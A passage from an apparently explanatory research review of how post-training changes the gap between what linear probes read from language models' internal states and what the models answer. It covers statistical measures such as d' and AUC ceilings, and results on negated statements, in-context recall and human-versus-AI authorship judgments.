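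A probe can also pick up an answer that was right earlier in the text but is now out of date, which doesn't help the model answer correctly. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, a text states what is in each box and then describes changes to the contents. A probe recovered the original contents in 54–87% of cases and the current contents in 0–29%.

Even a probe that tracks the right property may rely on information the model does not use. Researchers can test this by changing the internal state and checking whether the answer changes. At the last Pythia 1.4B checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha shifted the state towards the task the probe had identified, which corrected 174 of 271 errors. A random shift of the same size corrected 21. The model's answers respond to shifts in this direction, but this does not show that the unmodified model uses that direction to choose its answers.

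### Separating sensitivity from bias

The counterexample and Qwen3 0.6B both suggest measuring the model's graded preference instead of only its final choice. Laubrock does this with d' (pronounced "d prime"), a measure that psychologists use to study human judgments. It follows directly from the AUC:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The √2 comes from assuming that the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of the same width, with their centres d' standard deviations apart. If you draw one score from each and subtract the false statement's score from the true statement's, the difference has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so z(AUC) = d' / √2, and solving for d' gives the formula.

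An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d' of 1, 0.92 to a d' of 2, and 0.98 to a d' of about 3. A d' of 0 is chance, and a negative d' means that the scores carry information but put the statements in the wrong order. Villuri and colleagues saw this when they had Qwen3 4B answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the AUC was 0.03, or a d' of about −2.7. The model's scores separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but favored the wrong letter, which changing the threshold can't fix.

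Response bias is a model's tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the statement. A common measure is the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(share of true statements called "True") + z(share of false statements called "True")]

A positive c means a bias towards "False". Two invented models show how bias and sensitivity come apart.

| Invented example | Calls true statements "True" | Calls false statements "True" | Accuracy | c | d' |
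|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model biased towards "False" | 16% | 2% | 57% | 1.5 | about 1 |
| Model without bias | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0 | about 1 |

Suppose fine-tuning turns the biased model into the unbiased one. Its accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, although it separates true from false no better than before. A user would rightly call this an improvement. The gap between the probe and the model would narrow if measured by accuracy but stay the same if measured by d'. Both results would be correct, so it helps to report bias and sensitivity separately.

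The order of the options in a prompt can extremely bias a base model's answers. Laubrock asked OLMo 2's base model whether short chat messages came from a human or an AI. It answered "AI" for 89% of them when the prompt named the two options in one order, and for none of them in the other order. Laubrock therefore averages the scores over both orders.

### The same question in the same words

Post-trained models are trained on conversations with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. If each checkpoint gets the format it was trained on, any difference between them may come from the format. Laubrock therefore gives both checkpoints the same plain prompt for the main comparison, and separately reports how the post-trained model does in its own chat format.

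Using the same prompt for both versions can also skew the comparison. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3 0.6B separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.91 when given a plain text-completion prompt. The post-trained version scored only 0.60 with that prompt, but 0.887 in its chat format. Judged by the plain prompt alone, post-training seems to have destroyed most of this ability, but performance hardly changed when each version was tested in its usual format. When the two comparisons disagree this much, neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect of post-training. The 4-billion-parameter model did about equally well in both formats after post-training, so the problem may fade as models get larger.

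The prompt also affects the result. When Laubrock moved the question in the authorship test from after the text to before it, the measured change in d' from post-training shifted by 0.30 on average, while the change itself averaged only 0.43 in size. A result from one prompt on one model could easily reverse with a different prompt.

Base models may also put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False", in which case comparing those two words means comparing answers the model was unlikely to give. Laubrock excludes a condition from the statistical comparisons if the two words together get less than 30% of the probability. On negated statements such as the one about Bokaro, they got only 18% and 25% in the two Gemma 3 base models. A rise in d' from such a base model could mean that post-training taught the model to answer the question at all.

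Post-trained models can fail in a related way when researchers score the text they write. Qwen3 8B gave neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 written answers to the logic questions. Its accuracy was 84.8% on the written answers and 94.3% when Villuri and colleagues let it choose only between the two words. Researchers need to use the same scoring method at every checkpoint, or a difference in method can look like an effect of training.

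### One probe for all checkpoints or a new one for each

Post-training changes the model's weights, so the model may represent the same information differently afterward. A frozen probe, trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another, can fail even though the information is still there. A refitted probe, trained anew at each checkpoint, can adapt to the change. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that during reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as refitted ones.

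The refitted probe is the one to compare with the answers, because the gap concerns whether the internal states contain the information in any form that a simple probe can find. The frozen probe tests whether post-training reorganised the internal states. Laubrock runs this test from the base model to the post-trained one and in reverse. Laubrock first puts each checkpoint's numbers on a common scale, using that checkpoint's own average and spread, so a drop in d' should reflect a change in the direction that separates true from false.

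A refitted probe's accuracy can fall because the information has become harder for a linear probe to read, even if a more flexible classifier could still find it, or rise because training has made some easy clue more prominent. The choice of layer can also distort the comparison, since picking the best of 32 layers by test score slightly overstates how good that layer is. Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped one of their earlier plots for this reason. Laubrock avoids the problem by using the same relative depth in every model.

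### Ceilings

Because the AUC cannot exceed 1, large differences between nearly perfect probes can look small. The logic task shows how much this can matter. The last two columns of the table give the AUCs from Villuri and colleagues converted to d' with the formula above.

| | Probe AUC | Answer-score AUC | Gap in AUC | Probe d' | Answer-score d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
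| Qwen3 8B | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The gap is smaller in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, but how much smaller depends on the measure. It is about 90% smaller in AUC and about 60% smaller in d', where it falls from roughly 0.8 to 0.3.

d' has a ceiling of its own. A perfect AUC of 1 would make it infinite, so Laubrock caps the AUC just below 1, at a value that depends on the number of statements. The highest possible d' is 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748. If a probe reaches the cap at two checkpoints, the internal states may still have changed, but the measure cannot detect it. It also makes no sense to compare a probe at the cap for 100 pairs with answers to 748 pairs.

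### Why a smaller gap may not be good news

The gap is the difference between two scores, and post-training can change either one. The next table uses invented scores on a scale like K, and the same relative gap as Gekhman and colleagues' study.

| Invented example | Probe | Answer | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Answers improve | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 17% |
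| Probe gets worse | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Both improve | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 31% |

The absolute gap can halve because the answers improve, or because the probe gets worse while the answers stay at chance. Only the first change helps people who use the model. If a study reports only the gap, without the probe and answer scores, readers can't tell which change occurred.

In the last row, the absolute gap grows from 0.20 to 0.22 while the relative gap falls from 40% to 31%. The relative gap falls because the answers have improved, so the absolute gap is divided by a larger number. Whether post-training widened or narrowed the gap in this example depends on the measure, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

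With d', only the absolute difference between the probe and the answers is meaningful. Relative gaps don't work because d' is zero at chance. If the probe scored 2.0 and the answers 0.1, the relative gap would be 1,900%. If the answers had a negative d', the relative gap would be negative even with the probe far ahead.

### Post-training can improve the probe as well

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows that a probe's score can change during post-training, so it has to be measured along with the answers. The paper studies how well probes work as monitors for language models, and one of its tests is on truth. For this test, Wu and Wei built pairs of statements from Wikidata that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They trained a new probe for each checkpoint and measured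 its error (1 − AUC) on 36,000 test statements.

In OLMo 3, probes made fewer errors after post-training, whatever the number of labelled statements they had learned from.

| Probe error on truth | Base, 1,000 labels | Post-trained, 1,000 labels | Base, 1 million labels | Post-trained, 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.072 | 0.062 |

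With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so the improvement was complete after SFT. With 1,000 labels, DPO improved the 7-billion-parameter model further, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not the 32-billion-parameter model.

With a million labels, post-training raises the probe's d' on the 7-billion-parameter model from about 1.73 to 1.85, so the d' of the model's answers would have to rise by 0.12 to keep the gap the same. With 1,000 labels, it would have to rise by roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so the number of labels can affect whether a study reports a wider or a narrower gap. Post-training helps most when labels are scarce, which suggests that it mainly makes the distinction between true and false easier for a probe to find. The gain with a million labels is small compared with the effect of pretraining, during which the probe's error fell from 0.286 after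 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

Some of the improvement may come from the format. Wu and Wei used the same template for every checkpoint, presenting each statement as a user message. Post-trained models have seen far more of these messages than base models have.

The effect also varies between model families. Post-training lowered probe error in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), to between 0.60 and 0.87 times the base model's error. Wu and Wei had no 27B Qwen3.5 base model to measure, so they predicted its error, at 0.032. The post-trained Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B had slightly higher errors, 0.036 and 0.037, but the predictions can easily be off by that much, so this is not good evidence that post-training made the probes worse.

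Wu and Wei did not measure the models' own answers to these statements, so their results do not show whether the gap grew or shrank. The results do show why each checkpoint needs a new probe. If a study trained a probe only on the OLMo 3 base model and compared that probe's score with the answers of every later checkpoint, it would overstate how much of the gap post-training had closed.

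## When does supervised fine-tuning bring answers closer to the probe?

Laubrock trained separate probes for the base and post-trained versions of each model and scored the answers on the same statements, so the results show whether the probe, the answers or both changed. After supervised fine-tuning, two of the six base models went from judging negated statements poorly to judging them almost perfectly, while the probe's score stayed at its maximum. On statements about a wider range of facts, the answers of the same two models changed much less.

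### The models and the statements

Laubrock, who works at the University of Potsdam, released the study as a single-author preprint in November 2026. Most of it concerns a different judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Those texts are confidential or under copyright, so outsiders can't rerun that part. The truth judgments use public data, and one script in the study's code repository reruns the main analyses of negated statements. An independent rerun would be valuable, especially because AI tools helped run the analyses, helped draft the paper and reviewed the drafts.

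The six base models are Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. For OLMo 3, the truth tests used the Think line of post-training, which optimises for explicit reasoning. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 have no public checkpoints from directly after SFT, so a change in those models could come from any stage of post-training.

Laubrock used 748 pairs of statements from each of three sets that Marks and Tegmark published in 2024. The first set contains geographic statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India." The second contains the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. The third covers diverse facts, and the two statements in each pair share a subject and a relation but give different answers.

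OLMo 2 and Apertus handled the plain geographic statements almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the base model, with a d' of at least 4.38 against a ceiling of 4.54. This matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis because it is evidence against the idea that the two base models failed on "The city of Bokaro is not in China" only because they couldn't answer true-or-false questions. They contained the geographic information and could apply "True" and "False" to it in the same question format, so the failure must have something to do with the word "not".

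### Negated statements

The table gives d' for the negated statements.

| | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
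| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

The probe was at ceiling in every base model, but the models' answers ranged from perfect to worse than chance. The AUC, converted here from d', is the probability that a model leans more towards "True" for a randomly chosen true negated statement than for a randomly chosen false one. SFT raised it from about 71% to about 99% in OLMo 2, and from about 27% to practically 100% in Apertus, whose base model usually leaned more towards "True" for the false statement.

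A misplaced threshold explains only part of these failures. Both base models were very strongly biased towards "False", with a criterion c of 2.6 in OLMo 2 and 3.0 in Apertus. But if their scores form two bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would have given OLMo 2 an accuracy of only about 66%, and no threshold would have lifted Apertus above 50%. By contrast, a single number recovered most of the accuracy Qwen3 0.6B had lost on the logic task. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, SFT had to change which statements got the stronger preference for "True".

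The two Gemma 3 models seem to show the same improvement, but the evidence is weaker because their base versions rarely used the two answer words and may not have been answering the question.

Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already told true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly before post-training, so SFT had nothing to fix. Laubrock suspects that their pretraining data already contained material resembling instructions, which would blur the line between pretraining and SFT. Qwen3 stayed perfect after post-training. OLMo 3's d' fell from 4.54 to 3.77 at the SFT stage, which is a small drop in practice because d' exaggerates differences near the ceiling. At 3.77, the model still put true and false statements in the right order more than 99.6% of the time.

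The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the order of the prompt. In the main prompt, the question comes before the statement, so the model processes the statement with the question already in context. Laubrock also tested OLMo 2 and Apertus with the statement first. The base models did even worse, with a d' of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, while the SFT checkpoints reached 3.42 and 4.54, about the same as with the main prompt. The size of the original gap therefore depends partly on the prompt, but SFT removed most or all of it with either order.

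### Why the base models failed on "not"

Another probe test suggests a cause. Laubrock trained a probe on the plain geographic statements and applied it, unchanged, to the negated ones at the same checkpoint. If the direction that separates true from false plain statements also accounted for negation, the probe should have worked on both sets.

| d' on negated statements | Probe trained on plain statements | Model's answers |
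|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | −1.28 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | −1.43 | −0.88 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after SFT | 3.05 | 4.54 |

In both base models the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, as it would if it had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together. Bokaro and China don't, so the probe gives "The city of Bokaro is not in China" a low score, although the statement is true. The base models' answers may have gone wrong for the same reason, depending on whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not".

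That explanation fits Apertus better than OLMo 2. In the Apertus base model, the plain-statement probe and the answers were both reversed. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe was reversed but the answers were weakly correct, so something else must have contributed. After SFT, OLMo 2's answers were also far better than its plain-statement probe. Laubrock did not test whether the answers followed this probe from one statement to the next, which would be a more direct check. Laubrock ran the plain statements only on OLMo 2 and Apertus, so the results can't show whether the same probe would have worked in the base models that handled negation well.

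The perfect probe scores don't necessarily show that the base models had combined the geographic fact with the negation by the last position of the prompt, though Laubrock takes them as evidence of this. The probe was trained and tested only on statements containing "not", so it could score perfectly by learning that a matching city and country means "false". For that it needs only the geographic fact, even if the model hasn't combined it with the negation.

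The reversed scores of the plain-statement probe make this second reading quite plausible for OLMo 2 and Apertus. On this reading, their base models had all the information needed to answer correctly but had not finished computing the answer, and SFT taught them a missing step. Laubrock's reading is that the base models had already computed the answer and SFT taught them to express it. A probe trained on a mixture of plain and negated statements could help decide between the two readings, because a matching city and country would then mean "true" in half of its examples and "false" in the other half.

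The gap narrowed on either reading, and users of the fine-tuned models get better answers. The readings differ on how much pretraining contributed. Laubrock's experiments on where the change happens give some support to the idea of a missing step, at least in OLMo 2, where part of the improvement first appears in the model's internal states for the statement itself.

### A wider range of facts

On the third set of statements, the gaps started smaller and changed less. The gap is the probe's d' minus the answers' d'. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the d' values Laubrock reports.

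| | Probe, base → final | Answers, base → final | Change in answers | Gap, base | Gap, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 | +0.65 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 | +0.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 | +0.27 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 | +0.05 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
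| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 | −0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The gap narrowed in four models and stayed about the same in two. The two largest reductions were in the Gemma 3 models, whose base versions again rarely used the two answer words.

In OLMo 2, the gap shrank by 0.15, but users gained little because 0.10 of that came from a lower probe score and only 0.05 from better answers. In Apertus, both scores rose, and the answer score rose about twice as much as the probe score.

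Laubrock gives no confidence intervals for these differences. A rough calculation from the number of statements gives a standard error of about 0.07 for a single d' in this range. A change in the gap combines four such values, so its standard error would be about 0.14 if their errors were independent. It is probably smaller, because all four scores come from the same statements. Even so, the reductions in OLMo 2 and Apertus could be due to chance, as could the tiny increases in Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The reduction of 0.54 in Gemma 3 4B is too large for sampling error to explain easily.

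Three models have intermediate checkpoints, which show when their answers changed. Apertus had made most of its improvement by the end of SFT, when its answers scored 1.64. OLMo 3's answers had finished declining by then, at 1.35. OLMo 2's answers scored 1.77 after SFT, slightly below the base model, and a small rise to 1.84 came later. The published table gives probe scores only for the base and final models, so the gap after SFT can't be calculated.

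There is another reason to be somewhat cautious about the decline in OLMo 3. Its probe got worse on these statements, whereas Wu and Wei found that post-training improved truth probes on OLMo 3 7B. Wu and Wei put their statements in user messages, while Laubrock used a plain prompt. The Think version was also trained to reason at length before answering, but this test scores only the next word. A plain prompt may therefore understate what the post-trained model can do, as it did for Qwen3 0.6B on the logic task.

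### Recalling what the prompt says

True-or-false judgments about geography depend on facts from pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo 2 7B on information that appears only in the prompt, using the same four checkpoints from the base model to the final one. As in their Pythia experiments, the model had to recall which task the prompt assigned to one of several entities. The assignments are random and change on every trial, so the model can't know the correct one from pretraining.

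| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 51.5% |
| After SFT | 58 | 85.5% |
| After DPO | 49 | 87.8% |
| Final, after RLVR | 48 | 88.0% |

SFT removed 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared between the base and the final model. The probe's accuracy also rose, from 78.7% on the base model to 95.3% after SFT, and then levelled off. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared how the probe and the model ranked the possible tasks. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.37 to 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

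The paper doesn't specify whether these probe figures cover all the trials or only those the model got wrong. If they cover all the trials, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's fell from 27 percentage points in the base model to 7 in the final one. But elsewhere the paper often reports the probe's accuracy on failures alone. If it does so here, subtracting the model's accuracy from the probe's would be meaningless, because the model's accuracy on its own failures is zero by definition.

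Regardless of this, the number of trials where the probe was right and the model was wrong must have fallen by more than half.

| What the probe figure covers | Probe right and model wrong, base | Probe right and model wrong, final |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 trials | at least 109 | at most 48 |
| Only the model's failures | about 153 | about 46 |

In the first row, a probe that is right on 78.7% of 400 trials is right on about 315. The base model was right on 206, so it got at least 109 of the probe's correct trials wrong. The final model failed on only 48 trials, so it got at most 48 of the probe's correct trials wrong. The second row multiplies the number of failures by the probe's accuracy on them. Both calculations assume that the probe's accuracy on its test trials holds for all 400, and the second also assumes that its accuracy on failures stayed at about 95.3% after SFT.

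If the figures do cover only failures, the probe was right on 79% of the base model's failures and 95% of those that remained after SFT. Failures became much rarer, but in a larger share of them the internal state contained the right task. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) found a similar tendency across models on this kind of task. Among the 14 models with enough failures to measure, the more accurate ones tended to have higher probe accuracy on the trials they got wrong. So a model can have a small gap overall but a large one on its remaining mistakes.

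Ravulapalli and colleagues also checked whether a probe on this task detects which task belongs to which entity, rather than which tasks appear in the prompt or which one came last. They kept a list of eight assignments fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that relied on the list alone would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaged over 16 models, the probes beat this by 37 percentage points, and only the smallest Pythia model tested showed no sign of an advantage.

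In another experiment, the same researchers improved the OLMo 2 7B base model's answers without fine-tuning. Where the probe and the model disagreed on a question, they shifted the model's internal state towards the probe's choice, without using the correct answer to that question. Accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The base model's states therefore contained information that could have produced many more correct answers, although this doesn't show that SFT improves answers in the same way.

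These experiments used different numbers of assignments and different filler, so their accuracies can't be compared directly. For example, the final OLMo 2 7B model scored 94.3% with eight assignments and 88.0% in the checkpoint comparison. At 94.3%, the model failed only about 11 of 200 test trials, too few for Ravulapalli and colleagues to estimate the probe's accuracy on those failures.

The checkpoint comparison is also hard to verify. Ravulapalli and Chadha state that the files released with the paper lack the raw measurements behind it and the program that summarises them, which limits independent reproduction. The comparison uses one model family and one random seed. The drop from 194 failures to 58 is far too large to be sampling error, but the small differences between the last three checkpoints could be.

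Their result differs from Laubrock's. On negated statements, the probe was already at its ceiling in the base model, so only the answers could visibly improve, but on the recall task the probe had room to improve and did. SFT appears to have made the right assignment both easier to find in the internal states and more likely to determine the answer.

### When the answers have room to improve

Laubrock proposes that post-training improved answers where they fell short of what the model represented, but did little where the model's knowledge was the limit. The results on negated statements fit this well. The four base models with a large gap improved a great deal, and the two without a gap did not. The recall results fit too, since the base model failed on almost half of the trials and the probe found the right assignment in many of them.

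On the diverse facts, the larger the base model's gap, the more positive the change in its answer score after fine-tuning. This ordering holds across all six models in the table above, from +0.65 for Gemma 3 4B to −0.27 for OLMo 3, but with so few models it is suggestive at best. Part of the pattern also comes from the arithmetic, because the base model's answer score is used to calculate both the gap and the change. If that score is too low, both the gap and the improvement look too large. Sampling error of about 0.07 is too small to create the whole pattern, but the Gemma 3 models tend not to use the answer words, which could exaggerate both values for them.

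Knowledge may not have been what limited the answers on diverse facts. The argument that it was rests on the probes scoring well short of the ceiling, with a d' of about 1.8 to 2.3 in the base models, which would leave little extra information for the answers to use. But a probe's score is only a lower bound on what the internal states contain, and Laubrock had fewer than 1,500 labelled statements to train on. When Wu and Wei increased the number of labels from 1,000 to a million, the error of their truth probe on the OLMo 3 7B base model fell by almost half. Their statements were different, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but better-trained probes might well reveal a larger gap on diverse facts, and one that post-training left mostly open.

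A large gap also doesn't guarantee that SFT will close it. Laubrock tested the same models on whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe reached a d' of 2.93 and the answers only 0.16. SFT raised the answers to 0.20. In Apertus, the base model's probe reached 2.62, and SFT raised the answers from 0.14 to 0.32. On authorship, SFT made many of the answers worse.

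The training data may explain the difference. The true-or-false requests in OLMo 2's SFT data are mostly about factual claims. For Apertus, Laubrock searched a random tenth of the 3.7 million SFT conversations and estimated that the full set contains about 2,300 such requests. Many of these are mathematical statements with worked-out reasoning, and they often include negations. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a review was genuine. Fine-tuning may therefore need examples of a judgment, or a similar one, to connect the model's answer to information it already has.

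This is only a correlation across a few kinds of judgment in two models. The search looked for set phrases and could have missed requests with unusual wording. True-or-false requests also make up less than 0.3% of either dataset, and the far more numerous mathematics and reasoning problems might have made the models sensitive to words like "not". Removing the true-or-false requests and repeating the fine-tuning would separate these explanations, but Laubrock did not do this.

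## Why can supervised fine-tuning also widen the gap?

Supervised fine-tuning made two base models far better at judging negated statements, but Laubrock found the opposite trend on another task. The same six base models and their post-trained versions had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could usually distinguish human from AI text. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance before post-training and, on average, got worse after it.

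### What the probes detected

A model that judges whether a human or an AI wrote a text has the whole text in its prompt, so it doesn't have to recall a fact from pretraining, though it does need some idea of how AI writing differs from human writing.

Laubrock used three collections of texts. The short chats are messages that students wrote for a lab course and messages that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote on the same topics, all cut to 25 words. The newspaper segments pair a local journalist's articles with articles that GPT-5.4 wrote from the same facts. The textbook summaries pair the printed summaries of 119 chapters with summaries by ChatGPT.

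| | Human texts | AI texts | Probe, median d' | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 61 | 239 | 1.35 | d' of 1.73 |
| Newspaper segments | 38 | 65 | 2.66 | AUC of at least 0.99 |
| Textbook summaries | 119 | 119 | 3.70 | AUC of at least 0.99 |

The word-frequency classifier uses no language model, yet it matched or beat the typical probe on every collection. On the short chats, even a probe on the average token vector before the model's first layer reached a d' of 1.48. Most of the difference between human and AI texts was therefore in vocabulary and style, which a simple program could detect. The models' internal states also carried this information, but that is a much weaker kind of knowledge than an obscure fact stored during pretraining.

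The features that distinguish AI texts from human ones also differed between kinds of text, so a feature that marks a newspaper segment as AI-written can mark a chat as human-written. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments tended to rate the short human chats as more AI-like than the AI ones, with a d' of about −0.5. The probes in the table therefore have an advantage over the models, because each probe learned from labelled texts in the same collection it was tested on, while the models had to answer without labelled examples.

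### How the answers changed

The next table gives the d' of the answers from each base model and its final post-trained version, both given the same plain prompt. A positive value means the model tended to prefer the answer "AI" more strongly for AI texts than for human texts.

| Base → final | Short chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
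| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The answers got worse in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Three results from one model are not independent, so Laubrock averaged them within each model family and then compared the six averages. The mean change in d' was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that starts at chance, a fall of that size would lower the AUC from 50% to about 40%. The average d' fell in all six families, but only slightly in OLMo 2 (−0.10) and OLMo 3 Think (−0.06).

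These numbers measure graded preferences, and a user would often have seen no change in the answers. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Answers varied both before and after post-training in only three comparisons, and d' fell by 0.45 to 0.95 in all three.

The average decline largely persisted when Laubrock changed the prompt, but individual results often did not. Across three wordings, the mean change was −0.29, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording. Putting the question before the text gave a similar average, −0.30, but the families varied so much that the decline was no longer statistically significant. With that prompt, OLMo 3 Think improved by 0.38.

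For the models with public checkpoints, most of the decline came at the SFT stage.

| d' of the answers | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus, textbook summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2, newspaper segments | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 3 Think, newspaper segments | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Apertus, short chats | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
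| OLMo 2, short chats | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

There were three exceptions. SFT improved OLMo 2's answers on the chats (last row). The conversational version of OLMo 3 got worse on the chats only at the DPO stage, from −0.09 to −0.30. Apertus hardly changed on the newspaper segments at any stage.

### Did the gap itself widen?

Worse answers widen the gap only if the probe's score declines less than the answers' score. Laubrock refitted the probes at each checkpoint and reports the larger changes in their scores, measured at the last position in the upper third of the network. The change in the gap is the change in a probe's score minus the change in the answers' score.

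| Change from base to final | Probe | Answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, newspaper segments | +0.43 | −0.14 | +0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B, textbook summaries | −0.47 | −0.95 | +0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B, newspaper segments | −0.52 | −0.82 | +0.30 |
| Apertus, short chats | −0.26 | −0.47 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3, textbook summaries | −0.38 | −0.57 | +0.19 |
| OLMo 3 Think, newspaper segments | −0.41 | −0.56 | +0.15 |
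| Gemma 3 4B, textbook summaries | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B, newspaper segments | −0.57 | +0.09 | −0.66 |
| OLMo 3 Think, textbook summaries | −0.70 | +0.38 | −1.08 |

The gap widened in six of these nine cases. It also widened by at least 0.3 for OLMo 2 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, because the answers got worse and the probe did not. In the other three cases, the gap narrowed mostly or entirely because the probe got worse, so users gained little. OLMo 3 Think's improvement in answering on the textbook summaries is also doubtful, since the final model gave only about 30% of its probability to the two answer words.

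Post-training therefore tended to widen the gap on this task, though it made the answers worse more often. The cases in the table are also unevenly selected, because the published text highlights those where the probe changed most.

### Why a reversed order can't be a bias

After post-training, Qwen3's d' on the newspaper segments was −1.01, meaning that its preference for answering "AI" was stronger for a randomly chosen AI segment than for a randomly chosen human segment only 24% of the time.

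For this to happen, features of AI texts must raise the preference for "human", or features of human texts must raise the preference for "AI". A general reluctance to answer "AI" could not produce it alone, because that would shift every score equally and leave the order unchanged.

Laubrock checked that bias can change independently of order in these models by telling them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the answers towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and away from it in none. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. On average, d' changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction.

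A model may reverse the order because it applies one rule to every kind of text, and that rule may be wrong for some of them. A reversed order doesn't mean that the model recognised the AI texts and gave the wrong answer on purpose. To look for such a rule, Laubrock compared the answers on the short chats with 34 measurable properties of the messages. After post-training, most models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of an AI. But in these chats, the people used more long words and adjectives than the AI did, and the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the preference for "AI" rose from −0.04 in the base model to 0.24 after post-training.

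Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal. Earlier assistants did write formally, and many texts about AI describe them that way, but a current model that imitates a group chat does not. This explanation is plausible but untested. The text properties overlap considerably, so the correlations can't show which of them affected the answers. Qwen3 also had this tendency before post-training, and OLMo 2 acquired the opposite one during SFT, which fits its better answers on the chats.

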